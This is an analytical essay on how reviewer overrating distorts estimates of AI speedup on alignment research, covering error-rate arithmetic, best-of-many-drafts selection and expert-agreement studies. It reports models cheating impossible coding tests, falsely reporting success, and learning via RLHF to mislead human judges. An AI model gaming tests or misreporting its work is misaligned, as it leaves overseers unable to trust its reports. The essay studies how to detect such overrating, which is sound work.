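# Correcting estimates of AI speedup on alignment research for reviewer overrating

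## Why speedup estimates for alignment research depend on reviewers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to establish whether they do. Researchers train models not to deceive or flatter users, write tests that expose such behaviour, look inside models for signs of hidden aims, and use the results to argue about whether the next model will be safe to release. AI systems already do much of this work. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all research code at Anthropic, the company that makes it, according to Jan Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026).

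The size of the resulting gain matters because AI also speeds up capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that safeguards could fall behind if capabilities research speeds up more than safety research, and recommend that AI companies track the two separately. They also suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate because its progress is harder to measure. That difficulty also makes the speedup harder to estimate.

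The *speedup* is the valid research output per hour that people produce with AI, divided by what they produce per hour without it. A speedup of 2 means that people produce twice as much valid research per hour with AI, and a speedup below 1 means that AI slowed them down. The standard way to estimate this ratio is a randomised trial, which compares groups called *arms*, in this case the work people do with AI and the work they do without it. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run such trials. All but one of the 16 studies they discussed had at least two randomised arms, one with access to a language model and one without. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label for AI's effect because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

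Calculating a speedup from a trial requires the hours spent on each arm, the amount of output, and some measure of the output's quality.

### Hours, amount and quality

Even the hours in a speedup estimate can be hard to interpret, as a trial of software developers by the evaluation group METR shows. METR (2026) had 57 experienced open-source developers submit more than 800 tasks from their own projects, randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, and asked the developers to record their time. Tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time among developers who had taken part in an earlier trial and 4% less among new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

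Two of the problems METR judged less severe are directly relevant to research. Some developers found it hard to report how long a task had taken, since they often worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Others said the finished work differed in quality between conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they chose to write, so comparing hours meant comparing the time spent on different products.

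Counting output has a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, used a standard economic model to turn that figure into an estimate of research output. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as an old one. But in METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. When Kwa divides the code count by 1.83, a central value that Kwa calls "sketchy", and allows for AI helping less with high-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Others at METR disagree with the modelling, but any version would need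 some figure for code quality.

AI also changes which tasks people take on. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends four hours writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests (proposed code changes), and AI then halves the time that a pull request takes. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. If the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, the new day yields four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two numbers. It can be well below 1.5 when people use AI for work that they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026), which reports on a survey of technical workers, gives the example of an interactive dashboard that a researcher could build quickly with AI and only slowly without it, but that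 matters little to the project. In research, an expert reviewer usually has to judge how much such work is worth.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In much of capabilities research, a benchmark can replace the reviewer. A team that wants a model to solve more mathematics problems trains it, scores it on a fixed set of problems, adjusts the training and repeats. If a team with AI gains ten points in a week and a team without AI gains five, anyone can check the scores by rerunning the benchmark.

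Suppose a team trains a small model to deceive (such a model is called a "model organism") and finds a method that removes the deception. The team wants to know what the experiment implies about next year's much larger model, which may conceal its aims in ways the small one cannot. The team can't learn this from a benchmark score, so experts read the write-up and decide how much weight the result deserves, and they may well disagree.

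*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) sets out this difference in detail, using a basic distinction taken from Leike. A *crisp* task, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A *fuzzy* task, such as drawing a conclusion from a research paper, lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Tasks can be more or less fuzzy, and one that looks crisp may contain fuzzy choices. For example, an AI agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

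Reviewers can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they cannot state the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term *hard-to-supervise* for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they find many examples in the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it.

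Alignment researchers can't safely run the kind of test that let physicists abandon the aether, because it would mean deploying a possibly misaligned model where it could do serious harm. They therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over and how they fit together. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe make a strong case if their possible errors are independent, but a much weaker one if all ten rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave.

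Some alignment work does come with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two of the authors reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 cumulative hours. These results can be compared without anyone rating a write-up. Wen and colleagues call the task "outcome-gradable", unlike most of today's alignment research.

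Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, acknowledges that the team deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The score was unambiguous, but until someone ran that test, people had to use judgement to decide what it implied for larger models.

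Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best AI-found method beat the best human idea. This result still does not provide an estimate of speedup, as Chen and colleagues more or less accept. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

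Leike, who is more optimistic about how far scoring can go, describes automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task but argues that researchers have made progress measurable in several areas and spend only a very small fraction of their time on decisions based on taste. Leike may well be right about the time, but a judgement that takes an afternoon can determine whether a month of experiments counts as valid output, so these decisions could account for a large share of the error in a speedup estimate.

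### Why errors in AI-produced research may be harder to catch

Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss. Missed mistakes distort a comparison between arms when reviewers miss more of them in one arm, and Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect reviewers to miss more in AI-produced research.

Bowkis and colleagues call one of these reasons optimisation pressure. Developers train models partly on human approval, which tends to remove the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think that training optimises AI output for it more strongly.

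AI agents may also make "alien" mistakes that do not resemble human ones. An agent testing a model for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden objective) might put the word "scheming" in the test's file name, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, and a reviewer may not think to look for it.

Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it, and reviewers in a hurry catch less. The volume of work makes it harder to spot where one result depends on another. Such dependence is likely to be common, because agents share weights, training processes and data. This correlation is a particular problem for a speedup trial, because if reviewers overlook an error that recurs throughout the AI arm, collecting more papers of the same kind will not average it away.

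The remaining reason is that methods for aligning systems much more capable than people may eventually rest on arguments people cannot follow, in which case no human reviewer could find a flaw. This seems less relevant to a trial in which researchers use AI as an assistant on problems they already understand.

Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that models produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But these figures cover only behaviour that evaluators detected, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

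Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers are likely to miss some errors in AI-generated alignment research, but they did not measure how much reviewers overrate it. They did not give reviewers a set of AI-produced papers and a set of human ones and count the errors that got through. They conclude only that, after human review, AI-generated alignment research "could" contain more errors than equivalent human research.

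There are also reasons to think the reviewing error might be smaller in the AI arm. Chan and colleagues observe that AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that more capable systems could make fewer errors than people. They also report that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. A larger reviewing error in the AI arm is plausible enough that a trial should test for it, but the argument gives no basis for assuming a particular size.

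### Overrating and how to correct for it

*Overrating* is the amount by which reviewers' ratings exceed what a later, stronger check supports. The *measured speedup* is the speedup calculated from a trial's ratings without correcting them, and it may differ from the true speedup.

*Uniform overrating* is equally large in both arms. Suppose reviewers score papers out of ten, and later replication attempts support scores that are one point lower on average, whether or not the researchers used AI. *Differential overrating* is larger in one arm. If the replications support scores two points lower for the AI-assisted papers but only half a point lower for the unassisted ones, then part of AI's apparent advantage comes from the reviewing. We can't tell these situations apart from the original scores alone, and how much each one distorts the speedup estimate depends on the formula for the speedup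 ratio.

Three kinds of methods address the problem. An *outcome check* tests rated work by executing it, replicating it or scoring it against a known result, to show how much reviewers overrated the work in each arm. An *effort-matched baseline* is unassisted work given the same hours and resources as the AI-assisted work, so that a difference in effort is not mistaken for an effect of AI. *Bounds* are the lowest and highest speedups consistent with the ratings under stated assumptions about overrating. They are useful mainly when nobody can measure the overrating directly.

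## How overrating changes a speedup ratio

In the simplest kind of review, reviewers read a report and either accept it as valid or reject it. Two numbers describe how well they do this. *Sensitivity* is the share of valid reports that they accept, and *specificity* is the share of invalid reports that they reject. If a share p of the reports is valid, the share that reviewers accept is

Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p),

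where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The first term is the valid work that reviewers accept, and the second is the invalid work that they fail to reject.

These two kinds of mistake push the accepted share in opposite directions, and their net effect depends on how much of the work is valid. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work this out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for language models that grade other models' answers. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the accepted share is too high when less than 75% of the answers are correct and too low when more than 75% are. The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers of research. A field in which most reports are invalid is prone to overrating because reviewers have more invalid work to wrongly accept.

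### An example trial

In a hypothetical trial with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, researchers spend 1,000 hours in each arm. Without AI they write 100 reports, of which 40% are valid. With AI they write 200 reports, of which 25% are valid. Reviewers have the same sensitivity in both arms but a lower specificity for AI-assisted work.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
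| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Valid reports | 40 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Valid reports accepted | 36 | 45 |
| Invalid reports accepted | 6 | 45 |
| All reports accepted | 42 | 90 |

The measured speedup is 90/42, or 2.14, but the true speedup is 50/40, or 1.25. Anyone who saw only the reviewers' decisions would conclude that AI had more than doubled the output of valid research, when the actual increase was 25%.

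Reviewers in this trial overrate the AI-assisted reports more than the unassisted ones (differential overrating). Among the unassisted reports, 40% are valid and reviewers accept 42%, an excess of 2 percentage points. Among the AI-assisted reports, 25% are valid and reviewers accept 45%, an excess of 20 points.

To see how this enters the ratio, divide the number of accepted reports in each arm by the number of valid ones. Reviewers accept 1.8 reports for every valid report in the AI arm (90/50) and 1.05 in the other (42/40). The measured speedup is the true speedup multiplied by 1.8/1.05, which is about 1.71. In general, the number of acceptances per valid report is

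Se + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p)/p,

and the estimate is too high whenever this number is larger in the AI arm. A lower specificity makes it larger, and so does a lower valid share.

### Equal error rates

When reviewers are equally accurate in both arms, their errors rescale the measured difference between the arms but leave its sign correct. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) finds this for AI judges that score two versions of a software product. The measured difference in pass rates is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, where Se is the judge's sensitivity and Sp is its specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, this factor is 0.85, so a real improvement of 2 points looks like 1.7 points. Anyone who knows the error rates can divide by 0.85 to recover the true value.

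When we subtract one accepted share from another, the false acceptances common to both arms cancel out, but when we divide, they stay in both the numerator and the denominator. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives a worked example from medical research, where investigators identify events by linking records across databases. Suppose 10% of people exposed to a risk factor have the event, against 5% of unexposed people, so the true ratio is 2. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both groups, the observed rates are 13.5% and 9.25%, and the ratio falls to 1.46.

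Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give a formula for this effect. In the terms used here, let R be the true ratio of valid shares (with AI divided by without), let p₀ be the valid share without AI, and let L = Se/(1 − Sp), which is how many times likelier reviewers are to accept a valid report than an invalid one. The ratio of accepted shares is then

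R + (1 − R) / (p₀(L − 1) + 1).

If reviewers do better than chance, L is greater than 1 and the result lies between R and 1. Equal error rates therefore make the two arms look closer in quality than they are.

Equal reviewer errors in both arms make a speedup estimate too cautious if the arms produce the same number of reports, but can make it too high if the AI-assisted arm produces more. This is because a speedup depends on how many reports people write as well as the share accepted. Equal errors pull the ratio of accepted shares towards 1, so they pull the measured speedup towards the ratio of report counts, which is 2 in the example trial. If specificity were 0.9 in both arms, reviewers would accept 42 unassisted and 60 AI-assisted reports, for a measured speedup of 1.43, compared with the true 1.25.

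The bias changes direction if AI improves the reports instead of increasing their number. Suppose each arm writes 100 reports, with 40 valid without AI and 50 valid with it. The true speedup is again 1.25, but reviewers with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 accept 42 and 50, so the measured speedup is 1.19. Equally accurate reviewers therefore overstate a speedup if AI lowers the share of reports that are valid, and understate it if AI raises that share.

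Equal error rates can also produce unequal overrating. With a specificity of 0.9 in both arms of the example trial, the accepted share is 2 points too high without AI and 5 points too high with it, because the AI arm contains more invalid work. Uniform overrating would still distort the ratio. If reviewers accepted 10 percentage points too many reports in each arm, they would accept 50 and 70, for a measured speedup of 1.4.

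### Unequal error rates

When reviewers are more accurate in one arm, even a difference in pass rates is no longer safe. Schultzberg shows that the measured difference then equals

(Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) · (p₁ − p₀) + (Se₁ − Se₀) · p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀) · (1 − p₁),

where 1 marks the arm with the change under test and 0 marks the comparison arm. The first term is the rescaled true difference from before. The other two terms come entirely from the judge's unequal accuracy, and they can outweigh it. In Schultzberg's example, a change raises the true pass rate by 2 points, to 65%, but the judge is 3 percentage points less sensitive to outputs from the new version. The rescaled difference is 1.7 points and the added error is −1.95 points, so a real improvement looks like a loss of 0.25 points.

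The same reversal occurs in the example trial. The valid share is 15 points lower with AI. Rescaled by 0.8, this should appear as a 12-point drop, but the lower specificity for AI-assisted work adds 15 points (0.2 × 75%), so the measured difference is +3 points. Judging by the reviewers' decisions, AI appears to improve the average report slightly, when it actually makes it much worse.

Collecting more data doesn't correct this error. If the trial ran ten times as long, reviewers would accept about 420 and 900 reports, and the measured speedup would still be 2.14. The confidence interval would narrow around 2.14 and eventually exclude the true speedup. Schultzberg simulates a case with 1,000 tasks per arm and a true gain of 1.6 points, and finds that a 3-point gap in sensitivity gives the measured effect the wrong sign 58% of the time.

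VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, prove a limit on how far unequal accuracy can distort a ratio in medical studies, and the limit carries over to shares of valid reports. If the true ratio of shares is at least 1, it cannot be smaller than the measured ratio divided by the ratio of the sensitivities or the ratio of the false-acceptance rates, whichever is larger. In a trial where both arms wrote equally many reports, a measured ratio of 2.14 could be entirely spurious only if reviewers were at least 2.14 times as likely to accept a valid report, or an invalid one, when AI had helped to write it. A specificity of 0.7 with AI and 0.9 without it would meet this condition, because the false-acceptance rate would triple. The limit also assumes that AI does not lower the valid share, but in the example trial it does.

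Hiding from reviewers which reports had AI help should reduce overrating, but probably not eliminate it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) cites a large review of clinical trials that found systematically larger effects on subjective outcomes when blinding was absent or imperfect. The paper also notes that a treatment can itself change how easily an outcome is detected, in which case the bias remains even with perfect blinding. AI assistance seems likely to have this effect, because a reviewer who does not know that AI wrote a report still reads its fluent prose and tidy figures, and may still overlook a mistake that no human would make.

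Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, go further and argue that unequal error is usually the most defensible default. Investigators have only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, often from small validation studies, so they can rarely rule out a difference between groups. We think this default also makes sense for trials of research, though it leaves the direction of the inequality open.

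### When the errors cancel, and when they reverse

The measured speedup is correct when the ratio of accepted to valid reports is the same in both arms. The table below applies different error rates to the same reports from the example trial, so the true speedup is 1.25 in every row.

| Reviewers' error rates | Accepted without AI | Accepted with AI | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 1 in both arms | 36 | 45 | 1.25 |
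| Sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.9 in both arms | 42 | 60 | 1.43 |
| As above, but specificity 0.7 with AI | 42 | 90 | 2.14 |
| As above, but specificity 0.95 with AI | 42 | 52.5 | 1.25 |
| Sensitivity 0.6 with AI and 0.9 without; specificity 0.9 in both arms | 42 | 45 | 1.07 |

The first row shows the most useful case. If reviewers never accept invalid work and miss the same fraction of valid work in both arms, the missed work cancels from the ratio. *Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown* (2021) calls this a well-known result in epidemiology and cites a proposal to use a screening programme to remove false positives in practice. The equivalent in research would be to check the accepted reports thoroughly and discard the invalid ones. Reviewers could then be harsh without biasing the speedup, provided they were equally harsh in both arms.

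Never accepting an invalid report is a demanding condition, however. In simulated vaccine studies, *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* found almost no bias with perfect specificity and equal sensitivity. When specificity fell to 0.99, the estimated odds ratio was typically 8% to 38% too high, depending on the scenario. False acceptances matter most when valid results are rare. If only 2 of every 100 reports are valid, reviewers with a specificity of 0.99 will still accept about one of the 98 invalid ones.

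Equal error rates also cancel out of the speedup ratio when the valid share is the same in both arms, because reviewers then accept the same fraction of the work in each. For this to happen, AI would have to make people faster without changing the average quality of their work, which is possible but hard to know in advance.

As the fourth row shows, the errors in the example trial cancel only if reviewers have a specificity of 0.95 for AI-assisted reports, against 0.9 for the rest. Reviewers must accept invalid AI-assisted reports only half as often as invalid unassisted ones, because the AI arm contains more invalid work per valid report. Reviewers who were only slightly better at checking AI-assisted work would still overstate the speedup.

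If specificity with AI rises above 0.95, the estimate is too low. The detailed logs that Chan and colleagues mention could have this effect if reviewers read them. Prejudice against AI would instead lower sensitivity. In the last row, reviewers reject 40% of the valid AI-assisted reports, and most of AI's real benefit disappears from the estimate.

### Selecting the best of many drafts

So far we have assumed that reviewers see each report as it was first written. But drafting with AI takes little effort, so a researcher can generate many versions of an idea and submit the one that looks best. This selection usually improves the work, but it also increases overrating.

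The reason is statistical and applies even when reviewers are unbiased. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler analyse what happens when people choose the option with the highest estimated value. Suppose three ideas are each worth zero, and their ratings are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated idea will score 0.85 on average, because the highest score tends to go to the idea with the luckiest error.

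Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect when the errors are roughly normal. The expected overstatement of the best-scored candidate is

(1 − h²) · σ · κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For 4 candidates κ is about 1.03, and for 16 it is about 1.77. If reviewers' scores for competing drafts vary with a standard deviation of one point out of ten, and half of that variance is noise, the winner is overrated by about half a point with 4 drafts and 0.9 points with 16.

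Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having small language models rewrite their own instructions. They kept a rewrite if it scored better on a set of test questions, then compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. More questions reduce this noise because it comes from having few questions, but more drafts don't correct a reviewer who consistently misjudges a certain kind of argument.

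*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studies errors of this second kind. A model generates many candidate answers, a checker accepts or rejects each, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. Generating more candidates raises the chance that the submitted answer is correct only up to a ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

In the AI arm of the example trial, this ceiling is 50%, because half of the accepted reports are invalid. Suppose researchers with AI generate ten drafts for each of their 200 reports, without taking any longer, and choose a draft that someone with the reviewers' blind spots would accept. If the drafts vary independently, at least one of the ten will almost always pass. If the reviewers also make the same judgements again, they accept nearly all 200 reports, of which about 100 are valid. The true speedup rises to about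 2.5, so the selection helps, but the measured speedup rises to about 4.8. The gap between the accepted share and the valid share grows from 20 percentage points to 50.

The outcome is worse on problems that the AI cannot solve. If all ten drafts are invalid and reviewers have a specificity of 0.7, there is a 97% chance that at least one draft passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a related pattern when language models wrote programs and human-written tests checked them. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to harder ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. When wrong programs were penalized, further attempts eventually did more harm than good. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of AI-driven discovery, adds that with a fixed false-acceptance rate, invalid findings can accumulate faster than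 new genuine ones. Later work that builds on the accepted findings can also reproduce their errors.

Adding reviewers may help less than hoped. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A good record on individual items also gives little assurance that a judge can choose well among several. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested AI judges of research agents and found that they were less accurate when picking a verified output from among several flawed ones than when judging a single pair. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) offers an explanation. A judge can agree well with the truth overall by telling easy questions from hard ones, yet be unable to rank several answers to the same question. These results concern AI judges, and human experts may do better or worse.

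Researchers without AI also choose among their ideas, so selection inflates ratings in both arms, but more in the arm with more drafts. Anthropic suggests that AI agents could make up for weak research taste by running many cheap experiments, and expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck as a result. In its study of weak-to-strong training, the winning method recovered 97% of the performance gap on chat tasks, but 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, neither of which the agents had seen. Some of that drop may reflect real differences between the tasks, so we can't attribute all of it to selection.

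### Comparing alignment with capabilities

Overrating matters most when someone compares two speedups measured in different ways. Suppose a company runs a second trial, on capabilities research, with a benchmark instead of reviewers, and correctly finds a speedup of 2. It compares this with the 2.14 from the example trial and concludes that alignment research is keeping pace, perhaps even gaining slightly. But over a year, the capabilities team completes two years' worth of unassisted work, while the alignment team completes fifteen months' worth instead of the almost twenty-six months implied by the measured speedup.

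This comparison assumes that the benchmark is accurate, which may not be true. Teams that tune a method on a benchmark also select the best of many attempts, and Hu and Tang's results show how much that can inflate a score. If the capabilities speedup were also 1.71 times too high, the ranking of the two fields would be correct. But a team can correct much of this inflation by testing on fresh questions. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Fresh reports don't correct overrating in the same way, because a reviewer who misses a kind of flaw in the old reports will tend to miss it in the new ones.

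Another option is to score the alignment work with benchmarks too. Anthropic presents its August 2026 work on ten alignment failures as a step towards letting safety research keep pace. In one part, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of a stronger model and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. These scores are objective, but Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or new to have a benchmark, and that it did not test whether the gains persist after extensive further training.

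The speedup on the benchmarked part of alignment research can therefore be a poor estimate of the overall speedup. Without AI, an alignment team might spend half its hours on benchmarked work, which AI makes four times as fast, and half on judgement-heavy work, which AI does not speed up. If the team needs both in fixed proportions, its overall speedup is 1.6. A capabilities team with a speedup of 2 would gain more from AI, despite the fourfold speedup on benchmarked alignment work.

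Reviewers' error rates may also change as models improve, which could distort trends in measured speedup. If specificity for AI-assisted reports fell from 0.7 to 0.6 in the example trial, the measured speedup would rise from 2.14 to 2.5 with no change in valid output. There is some evidence of such drift in programming, where Iyengar confirmed on three coding benchmarks an earlier finding that wrong programs from more capable models are more likely to pass imperfect tests. For checkers that give scores, Iyengar attributes part of this to acceptance thresholds that no longer suit the stronger model. A threshold is easy to reset in software, but it is less clear how a panel of alignment researchers would do the equivalent.

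## Experiments on how reliably experts judge research

Correcting a measured speedup requires knowing how often reviewers are wrong in each arm. Most experiments on research judgement measure how often experts agree, which is easier because it doesn't require finding out which work was good.

### Agreement among safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports the main experiment of this kind on alignment research. Ten AI safety researchers judged 135 research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The proposals covered 45 research questions, and automated graders had selected three per question from 80 candidates. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 (typical output from a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

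Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. Preferences based on the initial scores matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion matched 68% of the time.

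Discussion alone did not produce this increase, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% after discussion, slightly lower than before. Among strong-confidence preferences, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but these figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance. All seven researchers who gave strong-confidence preferences after discussion agreed with others more often on those than on their initial preferences, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the researcher who gave about half of those strong-confidence preferences improved by only 2 points.

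Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark for AI models from strong-confidence pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, limiting how often any proposal could appear. Other researchers agreed with the preferred answer on 77% of these pairs, which Baig and colleagues treat as an estimate of expert accuracy. Without the four proposals that appear most often, agreement falls to about 70%.

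These filters suit a benchmark better than a speedup trial. A trial must count all the research in each arm, including reports that reviewers feel unsure about. Fewer than one in five post-discussion comparisons involved strong confidence. The 49% and 53% figures are therefore more relevant to a trial, although they may be too pessimistic. One model wrote all the proposals, graders had already removed the weakest, and 72% of the scores were 2 or 3. Reviewers would probably agree more often about a wider range of work.

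AI models could provide many more ratings than people, so their performance on the benchmark matters too. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, and the others were within the margin of error of guessing. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points on average. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its research question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question.

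However, a model that disagrees with experts may still be right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) judged choices of experiments by their results. The best model it tested, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score using less than half the computing time. This doesn't contradict the 60%, because designing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, but it shows why measuring outcomes is useful.

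Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so its estimate of expert accuracy is a rate of agreement between researchers who could all be wrong. AI also wrote every proposal, so there is no unassisted work to compare them with. The experiment therefore measures how much reviewers disagree, but not whether they overrate AI-assisted work.

### Random disagreement and shared bias

A reviewer's score reflects the quality of the work, errors particular to that reviewer, and errors that reviewers share. For example, one reviewer may skip a paragraph, while most reviewers may trust fluent prose too much. If the individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of one point, averaging 16 reviewers' scores reduces that standard deviation to a quarter of a point. But if every reviewer scores AI-assisted work one point too high, the average of the 16 scores is also one point too high.

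The same is true of decisions to accept or reject reports. The table below shows results for the example trial, in which the true speedup is 1.25, when a majority of reviewers decides on each report. Each reviewer has the original error rates, including the lower specificity for AI-assisted reports.

| Reviewers per report | Measured speedup if errors are independent | Measured speedup if all reviewers make the same errors |
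|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| 9 | 1.62 | 2.14 |
| 25 | 1.32 | 2.14 |

A larger panel can remove most of the overstatement if reviewers' errors are independent, but this takes far more reviewers than a trial is likely to have. If reviewers share the same errors, adding more of them doesn't help, because they all make the same decisions. Real panels presumably fall between the two columns.

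Agreement rates reflect reviewers' independent errors but can miss the errors they share. Two reviewers who each recognise the better of two proposals 62% of the time, with independent errors, will agree about 53% of the time, as researchers did on their initial scores in TASTE. Two reviewers who are always misled by the same flaw will agree on the wrong proposal every time.

Research reviewers make plenty of independent errors. At NeurIPS 2021, a machine learning conference, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, according to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026).

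Baig and colleagues used a model to classify 129 disagreements from recordings of the TASTE discussions by likely cause. They attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to one researcher not knowing about earlier work. A colleague can often correct such mistakes. They attributed another 44% to different expectations about how AI systems behave, or to different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. A larger panel would average out these opinions, but the average would still be wrong if most researchers wrongly expected a technique to generalise.

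Averaging did not help in TASTE. When Baig and colleagues averaged researchers' initial strong-confidence scores with their discussion partners', agreement with other researchers was 57%, compared with 59% before averaging. This is weak evidence against averaging, because the test combined only two people's scores at a time and covered only 44 comparisons.

Having reviewers check their own work may also reduce noise. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) had four people rate critiques of arguments for which no correct answer is available. One rater's scores initially differed from the group's final average by 0.123 on average, and by 0.077 after the rater double-checked them. Some of this improvement may be automatic if the group average includes the revised scores.

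### Experiments with known answers

An experimenter has to know which work is correct to detect a shared bias. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers, which were questions about long passages and programming problems. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually by having a second model imitate their judgements. Wen and colleagues applied it to two small language models and compared how people judged the outputs before and after training.

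Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for outputs from after the training, although the share of correct outputs barely changed.

The researchers also looked at problems the model got wrong both before and after training. On the passages, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On programming, it rose from 30% to 48%, so specificity fell by 18 to 24 points across the three comparisons. The example trial assumes a similar 20-point gap between arms, but with much more accurate reviewers.

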